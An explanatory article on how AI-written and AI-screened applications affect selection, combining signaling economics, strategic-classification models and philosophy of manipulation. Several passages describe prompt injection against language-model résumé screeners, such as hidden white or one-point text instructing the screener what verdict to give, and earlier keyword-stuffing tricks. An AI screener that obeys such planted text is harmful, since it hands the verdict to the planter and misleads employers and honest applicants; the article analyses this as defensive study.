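# AI-optimized applications and the evaluator's ability to judge them

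## How applications inform a selector, and what AI tools changed

An AI-optimized application is a job application, grant proposal or admissions essay that an applicant has written, adapted or sent with the help of AI to improve their chances of being selected. AI may correct a comma or write the whole text, and the applicant may use it for one application or several hundred. Many of the organizations that receive applications now also use AI to sort them. The selector, or gatekeeper, is the employer, funder or admissions office that decides who gets a scarce place. The evaluator is the person or program that reads and rates applications for the selector.

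When does help with an application stop informing the evaluator and start undermining its judgment? How does selection change once every applicant has the same help? The answers matter to the applicant, who may never reach a human reader without help, and to the gatekeeper, who bears the consequences of the choice. They also matter to other applicants, who can lose a place to someone who is better only at applying.

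### One application, from advertisement to decision

A hospital manager hiring a data analyst wants to know whether an applicant will write careful code, notice when a figure looks wrong, and stay in the job. The manager can't observe any of this before deciding. The economist Michael Spence built a theory on this problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). He described hiring as an investment under uncertainty, much like buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits money first and learns what the person can do only later, sometimes after months of training. Spence thought the same description fitted admissions, promotions and loans.

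The manager can check some of what the analyst puts in her application. A university will confirm a degree, a former employer will usually confirm dates, and a short test will show whether she can query a database. The manager has to infer the rest from signals. A signal is an observable feature of an application that the evaluator uses to infer a quality it cannot see directly. Spence reserved the term for features that applicants can alter, and so could optimize, such as education. He called features they cannot alter, such as race and age, indices.

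Spence argued that a manager can learn from a signal that applicants can alter if it costs less to produce for those who have the quality the manager is looking for than for those who lack it. He counted time and mental strain as costs, as well as money. If the cost is the same for everybody, everybody who wants the job sends the signal, and the manager learns nothing from it.

In an article for Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton School professor Judd Kessler separates two things that employers used to infer from a cover letter. One was the applicant's quality, since good writers with strong backgrounds found a good letter easier to write. The other was interest in the particular job, which employers inferred from tailoring, or fitting the text of an application to one opening. A letter that discussed a hospital's new records system took an evening to research and write, and someone applying to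 sixty employers was unlikely to do that for each one. Even a clumsy letter could therefore be evidence of interest. Kessler's account is a little oversimplified, since an unemployed applicant with free evenings could spend one on a job she hardly wanted, but tailoring could still be a useful signal without being reliable in every case.

But software has usually shaped the pool of applicants before the manager reads any letter. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018), a study of hiring technology for the research organization Upturn, describes hiring as a series of small decisions in four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. At the hospital, an advertising platform would first determine who sees the job ad. The online form would then include "knockout questions", for instance about a required certificate, and reject anyone who gave the wrong answer. Other software might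 grade or rank the remaining applicants. Rieke and Bogen found that such tools often automate rejections but seldom make the decision to hire. Employers had practical reasons to buy them, since filling a post at the time took a typical American employer six weeks and cost about $4,000.

Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. More than 90% of the employers used recruiting software to make a first cut or ranking. Most of the systems used stand-ins, such as a college degree for skill and work ethic, and most excluded people for a single shortcoming, such as a gap in full-time employment. Of the employers, 88% agreed that the process screened out qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they did not match the job description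 exactly. That figure reflects executives' opinions and is not a count of wrongful rejections, but it carries some weight because the executives' own companies bought the software. If the analyst has the right experience but describes it in the wrong words, rewording her résumé corrects an error of the filter.

The newest kind of filter is the AI screener, software that uses a language model to score, rank or filter applications. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) sets out a general design for one. The system collects the applicant's documents and prepares their text. The model receives that text together with the job requirements and the employer's screening rules, and returns a score, a shortlist recommendation, an assessment of each qualification or a comparison between candidates. The system stores the result, and a person reviews it or some further action follows. Older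 keyword filters only matched words, but a language model interprets them, so it can recognize that two differently worded careers meet the same requirement. It can also follow instructions, which a keyword filter could not, and it receives both the employer's rules and the applicant's text as ordinary language. Roy and colleagues therefore insist that the applicant's text may supply evidence but has no authority to change the rules.

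### Help before language models

Applicants who could pay for help were able to get it long before 2022. The Professional Association of Résumé Writers & Career Coaches dates from 1990 and has nearly 3,000 members, according to its *About Us* page. The World Privacy Forum's *2003 Job Search Privacy Study* (2003) reported that a professionally written résumé cost from about $50 to over $800, and that a client could expect to pay at least $250 for good work.

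The trade grew much larger in American college admissions. Cicciarelli (2021), in *Admitted to the Industry*, a law review note on private college counselors, reports that the counselors' two professional associations had a combined 300 members in 1996. By 2019, one of the associations estimated that 12,000 to 14,000 such consultants were working in the country, in an industry with revenue of about $1.9 billion. In a 2009 survey, 26% of high-school seniors with test scores in the 70th percentile or above said they had hired one. Cicciarelli's main case is Rick Singer, whose business began with legitimate counseling, including tutors for entrance tests. Singer later submitted invented athletic records with staged photographs and arranged bribes for exam supervisors. The crimes concerned facts and test scores, and nobody went to prison for improving an applicant's writing.

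Help with prose can mislead an evaluator about who did the writing. *The Changing Face of Admissions Consulting*, from Poets&Quants for Undergrads, notes that some universities ask applicants to sign a statement that they filled out the application themselves. The statement makes explicit a claim that is usually implied. Implied authorship is the claim, made by submitting a piece of work, that the applicant produced it in the way the evaluator expects. What the claim covers depends on that expectation. Few employers would feel deceived to learn that a senior executive had paid someone to lay out a résumé. But an admissions officer reading a personal essay assumes that a seventeen-year-old chose the subject and found the words. If a paid coach supplied both, that assumption is false even if every event in the essay took place.

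Applicants also learned to write for machines. *The Scanner-Friendly Resume*, careers advice from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, explains that computers search résumé databases for the employer's keywords, and recommends including as many of them as possible. Some job seekers went further and added the keywords in white type on a white background. Software extracts such hidden text, but human readers do not see it.

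An early, undated account in ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, describes a human-resources director at a large healthcare organization who believed her tracking system had broken because the same five applicants came top whatever she searched for. When she pasted one of their résumés into a word processor and turned all the type black, hidden keywords appeared between the paragraphs. The writer warned that if thousands of applicants copied the trick, keyword search would no longer distinguish between applicants, and recruiters would have to go back to reading every résumé.

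Firsthand's *Why Sneaky Resume Tactics May No Longer Aid Job Hunters* (2009) reports that software makers had begun to respond. One vendor's search engine gave little credit for keywords unattached to any job in the applicant's history, and pushed résumés that used keywords out of context to the bottom of the results. The article also describes Vincent Granville, an executive at a technology start-up, who put his keywords in plain view. His online résumé listed job titles he had never held under a heading that began "You need a...". It listed Google, where he had never worked, under a heading about the companies an employer would ideally like a candidate to have worked with. Given the wording of the headings, he said, "It's not a lie." He reported getting about ten emails a week from recruiters.

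Granville had found a blind spot, an error that an evaluator makes regularly and that an applicant can trigger without being better qualified. The search software matched the word "Google" regardless of the heading above it.

### What is new

The first change is that help with applications became cheaper. An assistant, meaning an AI system that helps prepare an application that the applicant then submits, does in minutes what a résumé writer charged hundreds of dollars for. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders welcome this. They argue that the wealthy have always had people to polish their letters, and that researchers whose first language is not English have had to buy help that others did not need. They accept using AI to improve a résumé or cover letter, but object to lying about identity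 or experience and to cheating in interviews.

This is a strong argument about fairness, but it does not solve the manager's problem. A letter that everyone can produce without effort is fairer to applicants but less useful for telling them apart. Kessler makes the second point and expects employers to turn to signals that still take effort, such as an hour spent over coffee with a current employee. Applicants who already know someone at the firm can arrange that more easily, so some of the old advantage may return.

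Employers also receive more applications. An auto-apply agent is an AI system that finds openings, fills in the forms and submits applications, so an applicant can apply without having read the advertisement. Volume had jumped once before, when applications moved online, and Rieke and Bogen say that surge led employers to buy tracking software. Recruiters now handle roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to figures in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026). AI may not account for the whole rise.

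As a result, evaluators receive more applications than they can read with care. Schneier and Sanders point out that many institutions had unintentionally relied on the difficulty of writing to limit submissions. Their example is the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which stopped taking submissions in 2023 when machine-written stories swamped its editors.

The third change is that gatekeepers now use AI. In a survey cited by Fortune (2024), half of companies already used it in hiring, and as its use spread, applicants returned to the white-type trick. When the screener is a language model, an applicant can hide not only keywords but also an instruction telling it what verdict to give. Security researchers class this as prompt injection, which means planting text in material that a model processes so that the model carries out the planter's task instead of its own. *Measuring Real-World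 Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text in about 1% of nearly 200,000 résumés. It describes the usual methods: type in the color of the page, one-point type, text placed outside the visible page, and layers in the file that software extracts but the screen never displays.

### Three effects on an evaluator

AI tools can improve the text of an application, increase the number of applications, or influence the evaluator's reasoning. These effects call for different remedies, but people often discuss them together as "AI in applications".

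Improving the text of an application can leave the evaluator better or worse informed. Suppose a nurse applies for the analyst's job, and her AI assistant points out that the infection audit she ran on her ward was data analysis. She includes it, and the manager learns something true and relevant that the nurse would have left out. But the same assistant will write an equally fluent letter for an applicant with no such experience and little interest in hospitals. The quality of the writing then no longer helps the manager tell the two applicants apart, even if every sentence in both letters is accurate.

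When AI multiplies the number of applications, the volume can do harm even if no single application contains anything wrong. A manager who gives five minutes to each of 40 applications spends three hours and twenty minutes. If 400 arrive and the manager has the same amount of time, each gets thirty seconds, or a filter removes most of them unread. This mostly harms other applicants, including those who wrote to one employer with care. Part of the harm is that employers stop replying. *Applicants 'ghosted' as AI floods job market* (Edmunds, 2026) reports from New Zealand on a survey by the employment software company Employment Hero, in which 44% of the workforce said that an employer had stopped replying to them during a job search. The company's local manager partly blamed the number of applicants, but a survey of this kind cannot show how much of the silence AI caused.

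Employers are partly responsible for the surge in applications. According to data from the hiring-software firm Greenhouse, reported by Walker, companies are not actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of the jobs they post in a typical quarter. Applicants who cannot tell these postings from real ones have good reason to apply widely. Only 21% of the recruiters surveyed were "very confident" that their systems were not discarding qualified people.

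A hidden instruction differs from both because it acts on the evaluator's reasoning. It adds nothing to what the screener knows about the nurse. If it works, the verdict no longer depends on her qualifications, and anyone who pasted in the same line would have received the same verdict. A human reader who found a note asking for top marks would recognize it as a request and could ignore it, but an AI screener that fails to separate evidence from instructions cannot.

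Concealment does not mark the boundary exactly, since Granville's headings were visible to anyone. Keywords in white type are harder to classify than hidden instructions. Dartmouth's *The new arms race* (2025) reports that some candidates say the words are not a lie because they relate to the job, while employers compare the practice to stuffing a website with invisible tags to climb the search results. The candidates have a point when the skills are real, but the person who reviews the ranking still cannot see what produced it, which hurts the employer and whoever ranked lower.

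In *Hacking AI Resume Screening with Text in a White Font* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Schneier doubted that this trick was worth much, because a human would eventually notice the missing skills. A reader replied that it could be useful when a posting demanded five years' experience with a two-year-old technology. No honest applicant could pass that filter, including those who knew the technology best.

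## Economic models of signals and gaming

Whether an applicant gains from polishing a letter or planting keywords depends on how much effort it takes, what the job is worth and how the employer reacts. Economists and computer scientists modeled these factors before language models could write a letter. Their models differ on what happens when help becomes cheap, mostly because they start from different assumptions.

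### The condition for an informative letter

Spence illustrated his theory with an employer who faces two groups of applicants. Members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer, and members of Group II are worth 2. A unit of education costs 1 for Group I and 0.5 for Group II. In the example, education does not make anyone more productive.

The employer guesses that everyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, belongs to Group II, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1. Reaching y* therefore raises an applicant's wage by 1. Group I stays below y* if reaching it would cost them more than 1, and Group II reaches it if the cost to them is less than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer's guess is then always right, so the next applicants face the same wages. Economists call this outcome separation because the two groups send different signals.

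An education requirement of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than one of 1.1, but it costs Group II more. If the groups are the same size, an employer who ignored education would pay everybody 1.5, and even Group II would be better off. The MIT economist David Autor teaches the model as a case in which a free market produces too much information, because conveying it can cost more than it is worth.

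The same reasoning applies to a cover letter. Suppose a job is worth 5 to whoever gets it, and a good letter costs a strong applicant 2 and a weak applicant 6, because the weak one needs more time and help. Of 100 applicants, 30 are strong, and the employer has 30 posts for people who send good letters. A strong applicant who writes one gains 5 − 2 = 3, while a weak applicant loses 1 even if the letter succeeds. Only the strong applicants write, so the employer can trust every good letter. The letter separates strong applicants from weak ones only if the value of the job lies between the two costs.

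Now suppose an AI assistant cuts the cost of writing a good letter to 0.1 for everyone. All 100 applicants send good letters, and 30 of them are strong. An applicant with a good letter therefore has a 30% chance of being strong, the same as before the employer read any letters. An employer who picks 30 letters at random will hire 9 strong applicants on average.

Still, no applicant can safely stop writing letters as long as the employer takes a missing one as a sign of weakness, because a letter costs 0.1 and gives a 30% chance of a payoff of 5. Spence foresaw this outcome and wrote that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

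| | Letter costs 2 (strong) or 6 (weak) | Letter costs 0.1 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Good letters received | 30 | 100 |
| Strong applicants hired | 30 | 9 on average |
| Total spent on letters | 60 | 10 |
| Expected gain of each strong applicant | 3 | 1.4 |
| Expected gain of each weak applicant | 0 | 1.4 |

The change raises applicants' combined benefit, after the cost of writing, from 90 to 140. But strong applicants lose more than half of their benefit, and the employer fills 21 of the 30 posts with weaker people. On these numbers, the change does more harm than good overall only if a strong hire is worth at least 2.4 more to the employer than a weak one. That seems likely for a data analyst in a hospital, but it may not be for a week of routine work.

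### When the strong keep an advantage

In practice, a strong applicant may still find it easier than a weak applicant to write a good letter, even with the same assistant. The employer can then separate the two again by demanding a more elaborate letter. Suppose a letter's cost is proportional to how elaborate it is. To keep weak applicants out, the employer must demand a letter that costs them slightly more than 5. At the old costs of 2 and 6, that is about five-sixths of a standard letter, which costs a strong applicant about 1.7. If an assistant cuts the costs to 0.4 and 0.5, the employer must demand the equivalent of about ten standard letters, which cost a strong applicant about 4. Proving one's ability then costs more than twice as much, even though each page costs less, because the strong applicant's relative advantage has shrunk.

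The length of a cover letter is also limited in practice, because evaluators won't read ten pages. Spence noted that even when a signal's cost differs between applicants, it cannot separate them unless some available level of it is worthwhile for stronger applicants but not for weaker ones.

Vaccari's *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) develops this into a model that includes the companies selling the assistance. Applicants have high or low ability, the employer cannot see who used AI, and each unit of AI help saves low-ability applicants more effort than high-ability ones. As in the example, easier imitation can raise the standard that high-ability applicants must meet, and they can end up worse off even when the employer still identifies them all correctly. Vaccari credits Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026) with a similar result in a model where workers also build skills.

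Vaccari's model can also produce pooling, in which weak applicants using AI and strong applicants writing by hand send the same letter. A weak applicant who has already paid a subscription fee can match small improvements at little extra cost, so a strong applicant needs a much better letter to stand out, and writing one may take more effort than recognition is worth. In partial pooling, some weak applicants send the shared letter and the rest reveal themselves by sending a basic one.

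The employer's ability to tell able applicants from weak ones depends heavily on how companies charge for AI help. When two or more providers sell the same finished technology, competition eliminates the subscription fee and lowers the usage price to the cost of computing, and the employer can again distinguish the groups. A monopolist may earn more by selling to weak applicants and making the two groups look alike. The result for competition assumes that able applicants keep some advantage when everyone uses AI. If both groups had identical costs, as in the table, cheaper AI would not help the employer.

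The model also includes a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial, in which AI is less able to substitute for the applicant. An employer that can run enough trials no longer needs the letter to tell the groups apart. But a smaller increase in trial capacity can backfire, because a monopolist may respond by switching from strong customers to weak ones.

### Applicants who respond to a scoring rule

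Screening software changes the order of events because the employer fixes a rule first, and applicants who know or guess the rule then adapt to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between "Jury", who publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and "Contestant", who can then change his features at a cost. Contestant makes the change if it gets him accepted and costs less than acceptance is worth to him. Jury wants its verdicts to match what Contestant was like before the change.

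Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that learns that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child will do. If the school uses this number for admissions, parents can buy books that nobody reads. They define gaming as using methods that are not dishonest or against the rules but give an unintended advantage. Adding an employer's keywords to a résumé fits this definition, at least when the applicant has the skills, but lying about experience does not.

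The remedy is to anticipate applicants' gaming when setting the rule. Suppose a résumé score of 60 marks a qualified applicant, the job is worth 5, and each extra point takes rewording time worth 0.5. Applicants can profitably add up to 10 points. If the employer sets the bar at 60, everyone who starts above 50 gets in, but if the bar is 70, only those who start above 60 do, and they are qualified. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the researchers were partly wrong about how hard gaming was for them.

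Raising the cutoff works only if gaming is expensive. If an AI assistant cuts the cost of gaining a point to 0.01, an applicant who values the job at 5 would be willing to buy up to 500 points. On a 100-point scale, no cutoff would exclude that applicant.

An employer might prefer to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy is a robust defense, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) argues that secrecy also leaves the employer less informed, because applicants respond to their own estimate of the rule, which the employer does not know. Methods that assume applicants respond to the real rule can therefore mislead.

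### Who pays for the higher bar

Raising the bar from 60 to 70 let the employer pick the right people, but it also burdened some of them. A qualified applicant who starts at 66 now has to raise their score by 4 points to be accepted. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden as the average cost qualified people incur to be accepted. They proved, for a broad class of cost functions, that any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary one when applicants are strategic also increases this burden.

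The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose each point costs some applicants 1 instead of 0.5, perhaps because they have no friend in the industry to tell them which words to use. The applicant who starts at 66 now faces a cost of 4 instead of 2. A qualified applicant who starts at 62 would face a cost of 8 for a job worth 5, so they give up. Milli and colleagues showed that when one group faces higher costs than another, the gap between their burdens never shrinks as the bar rises, and generally widens. Under a further condition on costs, the same happens when the qualified members of one group start with lower scores.

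They illustrated this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, and a higher threshold for lending widened the gap in burden. The scores and repayment data were real, but the researchers assumed the cost of raising a score, so the size of the simulated gap is only illustrative.

If the gap between groups exists only because one group finds it harder to raise its scores, an assistant that makes this equally easy for everyone closes the gap, but it also makes the score threshold useless for filtering applicants.

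### Gaming and improvement

In Hardt's model, every change an applicant makes counts as gaming. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan object that some of the effort may be what the evaluator wants. A candidate can prepare for an interview by learning the material or by memorizing answers found online, and both raise the score.

In one economic model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. Each activity raises one or more features that the evaluator can observe, and the evaluator scores those features without seeing the effort behind them. The evaluator also decides which activities count as improvement, so practicing clear prose might be improvement for a press officer but gaming for a data analyst.

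Suppose an hour spent learning to query databases adds 2 points to the analyst's test result and 2 to the rating of her letter, because she has something real to write about. An hour of memorizing test answers adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of polishing adds 3 to the letter alone. If the employer scores only one of the two, the shortcut for that one earns her more than studying does. But if the employer gives both equal weight, an hour of study earns 4 points and an hour of either shortcut earns 3, so she studies. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same figures for a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework.

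They generalize this with a quantity called substitutability, or κ. It is the least total effort, in any mix of activities, that raises every feature at least as much as one unit of the desired effort does. Replacing an hour of study with shortcuts takes two-thirds of an hour of memorizing and two-thirds of an hour of polishing, or 80 minutes in all. Since studying takes less time than the shortcuts, κ equals 1. They prove that whenever κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features leads a rational applicant to put all her effort into the desired activity. If κ is below 1, no rule that rewards higher features can get her to spend any time on it.

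An AI assistant can push κ below 1. If polishing now adds 30 points an hour, the analyst can replace an hour of study with 40 minutes of memorizing and 4 minutes of polishing. No choice of weights on the test and the letter will then make her study. If the test counts heavily, memorizing is the best use of her time, and if the letter counts enough to prevent that, polishing is. The employer has to change what it observes. For instance, it could use a test whose answers can't be memorized and ignore the letter.

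This result assumes that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for applicants who do not fully understand how they are judged. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a version of the model by Harris and colleagues with several rounds, in which real improvement carries over to the next round and gaming does not. In that version, the evaluator can encourage a wider range of useful behavior. For example, an analyst who learns to query databases keeps the skill for her next application, but a letter polished for one hospital is of little use at another.

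### When people differ in their ability to game

In Spence's model, applicants differ only in productivity, and more productive applicants can acquire the signal more easily, so a strong signal indicates a strong applicant. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let people differ both in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. Their slides on a later paper, *Improving Information*, explain that gaming ability can include skill at manipulation, how much a person stands to gain, and willingness to cheat.

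An employer who sees a high score can't tell whether it comes from a good applicant who did little or a mediocre one who gamed a lot. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the score as

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how strongly the decision depends on it. Higher stakes or easier manipulation make the second term larger, so the score reveals more about γ and less about η.

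If natural action and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally across applicants, natural action accounts for 1/(1 + (mβ)²) of the variation in scores. That share is 80% when mβ is 0.5 and 20% when mβ is 2. The applicants are the same in both cases, and only the reward for a high score or the ease of raising it has changed.

Frankel and Kartik conclude that the employer should commit to weighting a gameable score less than the data seem to justify. In their illustration, an employer who studied scores from before anyone had a reason to game them would give them a weight of 1. After applicants react and the employer refits the rule, the weight might settle at 0.7. A weight of 0.6 might be best because it discourages some gaming. Refitting the rule to scores collected at that weight would raise it to 0.75, so the employer has to resist refitting.

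An employer may find this hard, since ignoring useful data puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that use them. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends the idea to several features. The most accurate scoring rule underweights some features to deter distortion and overweights others to keep scores right on average.

In the formula, differences in gaming ability, γ, make the score less informative. If everyone had the same γ, everyone's score would rise by the same amount, and the employer could subtract it. An assistant makes manipulation easier, which raises m, but it may also narrow the differences in γ. If the second effect is larger, the score becomes more informative.

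In the formula, equal help preserves the differences between applicants because it adds to their own work. In the letter example, it destroyed all the information because it brought every letter to the same standard. Correcting the spelling in everyone's draft is closer to the formula, and generating every letter from the job advertisement is closer to the letter example. Differences in willingness to cheat may remain in both cases, because some applicants will use hidden text and others will refuse.

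### When cheap writing adds information

Milli and colleagues give an example in which grammatical errors mislead the evaluator. Unqualified applicants are less careful and make more errors on their forms. But non-native speakers make errors even when they are careful, so a qualified non-native speaker looks worse than an equally qualified native speaker.

An AI assistant that corrects every applicant's grammar removes the unfair penalty for errors that come from language background, but it also removes any evidence of carelessness. An evaluator who already allowed for language background would lose a little information, while one who wrongly took every error as a sign of carelessness might judge better without the errors.

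The larger gain comes from facts that an applicant would otherwise have left out, such as the nurse's infection audit. The manager can ask to see the audit, and an applicant who never did one cannot produce it. A letter that takes little effort to write is therefore most likely to inform an employer when it contains checkable claims and the employer checks them.

Under Spence's condition, lowering the cost of writing letters can also create a signal where there was none. If the employer gives letters little weight, so that a good one raises the chance of a job worth 5 by only 10 percentage points, writing one is worth 0.5. If it costs strong applicants 2 and weak applicants 6, nobody writes one, and the employer learns nothing from letters. If an assistant cuts both costs to a tenth, strong applicants write letters at a cost of 0.2, while weak applicants, whose cost is 0.6, do not. This works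 only if help reduces everyone's costs in proportion, whereas Vaccari assumes that it helps weak applicants more.

The loss of a signal also does less damage where something else sorts the applicants. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate a Spence-style model on data from an online market for freelance work. They point out that competition on price alone would match people to jobs efficiently if the most able workers always had the lowest costs, because those workers could underbid everyone else. Price cannot sort applicants this way at a hospital that pays all its analysts on a fixed scale.

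## Where persuading an evaluator ends and disabling judgment begins

The economic models measure how much a gatekeeper learns from an application, not whether the applicant has wronged anyone. A hospital manager can learn nothing from a hundred flawless cover letters even though nobody lied, and can learn something true from keywords that an applicant hid in white type. Philosophers have mostly treated the moral question as one about manipulation, which they usually distinguish from both giving people good reasons and forcing them.

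### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) surveys the main accounts of manipulation. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as subliminal advertising would if it worked the way people imagine. Read literally, this definition excludes nearly everything applicants do, since a manager who reads a flattering letter still thinks about it. If the definition is broadened to cover every influence that isn't a reason, it includes too much. Noggle's example is dressing up for an interview. One day's clothes reveal little about what a person is like for the rest of the year, but it would be odd to call wearing a suit manipulation.

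*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, gives a narrower version. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". This definition fits hidden text well, but it doesn't fit nagging or guilt trips, which people notice and still call manipulative. It also fits Vincent Granville's misleading résumé poorly, because nothing in the résumé was hidden.

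Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, feel a misplaced emotion, or pay attention to something that hardly matters to the choice. On this view, a résumé with no false statements can still trick its reader, for instance by giving half a page to two weeks at a famous company. Claudia Mills, whom Noggle quotes, describes manipulators as people who knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones.

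The remaining account is about pressure that makes refusing harder but not impossible. Applicants can rarely put that kind of pressure on a stranger, but they can appeal to feelings. In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) imagines a girl who cries when her mother says she will miss the school play. If the tears are sincere, the mother learns something she ought to consider, but if the girl is faking, she is manipulating her mother. The same applies to an admissions essay about a hard childhood. An officer moved by a true story is responding to a fact about the applicant.

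Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers every kind of manipulation. The one he finds most useful for law is influence, without lies or deception, that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) objected to manipulation because it is an affront to people's dignity and because it may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator instead of what is good for them. An AI screener presumably has no dignity, but the objection about welfare still applies because the hospital ends up with a worse analyst.

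Noggle retells an example from Joel Rudinow that shows who the victim is in such a case. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer takes him to the hospital, where the psychiatrist sees through the act but has to admit him because the hospital's rules require it when an officer asks. The man tricked the officer and used the hospital's rules to get past the psychiatrist. Someone who plants text for an AI screener does something similar to the manager, who sees only the twenty highest scores. The manager may believe the scores, or may suspect them but have no time to look further. Either way, the manager loses control of the choice, so it matters little whether the software can hold a belief.

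### Contests and their rules

Some trickery isn't wrong, such as the misdirection in games and athletic contests that Noggle mentions. An applicant might claim the same license, since only one person gets the job. But a soccer player who feints past a defender fools an opponent who expects feints, while a player who dives to win a penalty fools the referee, and the hospital manager is closer to a referee than to an opponent. Patricia Greenspan similarly argues that manipulation, when it is wrong, is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. The usual terms between applicants and evaluators allow a good deal of self-promotion, but they don't allow applicants to set their own scores.

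The philosopher Arthur Applbaum argued in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that a role in a contest does not permit people to do what would otherwise be wrong. A lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false has deceived the jury, even if the profession calls it advocacy. By the same argument, applicants can't excuse inventing a job by calling it "personal branding."

Joseph Heath is more permissive. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society tolerates hard competition between companies because the public benefits from it. A company may therefore try to beat its rivals, but it should not profit from conditions that prevent competition from producing that benefit, such as customers' ignorance. Competition for posts is useful to the extent that it puts capable people in them. An applicant who gets a post by triggering an evaluator's blind spot does not serve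 that purpose.

In *Pitting People Against Each Other* (2020), Waheed Hussain objected to institutions that make people secure important goods at one another's expense. His criticism applies more to the employers and governments that set up these contests than to an applicant who needs the income.

### Four tests

Anne Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether it is really a problem. The accounts above, which weren't written about job applications, yield four such questions.

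The trickery account leads to a test of whether the evaluator receives true and relevant information. Relevance matters because drawing attention to something trivial, even if it is true, is also a way of tricking people.

The covert-influence account leads to a disclosure test of whether the method would still work if the evaluator knew about it. Alan Strudler, another philosopher in Noggle's survey, thinks manipulation occurs whenever a chain of events changes someone's behavior "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Sunstein adds a practical symptom, which is that people who learn they were manipulated tend to feel betrayed or used and ask why they weren't allowed to decide for themselves.

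Sunstein's concern for reflective choice suggests testing whether the evaluator can still examine what the applicant has supplied and correct the verdict. He counts undue complexity as a possible form of manipulation because it can keep people from understanding their situation even when they are told nothing false.

The final test, the swap test, is whether the method would work equally well for an unqualified applicant. Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and a method that raises everyone's score by the same amount tracks no reason for hiring one person over another. Heath's view of competition also supports this test.

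The table applies the tests to eight things that applicants do, with or without an assistant. "Yes" counts in the applicant's favor.

| Practice | True and relevant? | Survives disclosure? | Can the evaluator check? | Works better for the qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes | Yes, unless the job is writing | Yes | No |
| Tailoring true facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omitting weaknesses | Partly | Usually | Yes, by asking | No |
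| Inventing experience | No | No | Often | No |
| Wording chosen to trigger a known bias | Yes | No | Rarely | No |
| Hidden keywords for real skills | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Yes |
| Hidden instruction | No | No | No | No |
| Mass sending of accurate letters | Mostly | Partly | Not at high volume | No |

Tailoring passes every test. The nurse who mentioned her infection audit could even admit that an AI assistant suggested mentioning it. Hidden instructions fail all of the tests, and the other practices pass some and fail others.

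### Where the tests disagree

Proofreading with a spelling checker fails the swap test because it helps careless applicants at least as much as careful ones. Wearing a clean shirt fails it too. Hardly anyone would call either one manipulation, so the swap test is too strict on its own. It also matters whether the evaluator relies on the feature. A manager hiring a data analyst probably doesn't care who corrected the punctuation in a letter, but one hiring a press officer does, and may take the corrected letter as a sample of the applicant's own prose.

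Omissions are harder to judge because a résumé can contain only true statements and still leave a false impression. Sunstein counts this as deception, giving the example of a seller who emphasizes to a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years when it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The result of the disclosure test depends on what one imagines disclosing. The general practice of leaving out jobs that went badly passes because managers know about it and read résumés accordingly, but a nurse's silence about a suspended license would fail.

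Inventing a job on a résumé is dishonest, but it doesn't impair the hiring manager's judgment. The manager reasons properly from a false statement, which a phone call to the supposed employer would expose. A call wouldn't reveal wording that triggers a bias. Suppose an AI screener gives higher scores to résumés that contain the phrase "results-driven". An applicant who adds the phrase hasn't lied, but the score rises for a reason the manager would reject, and the manager probably doesn't know the screener has this preference.

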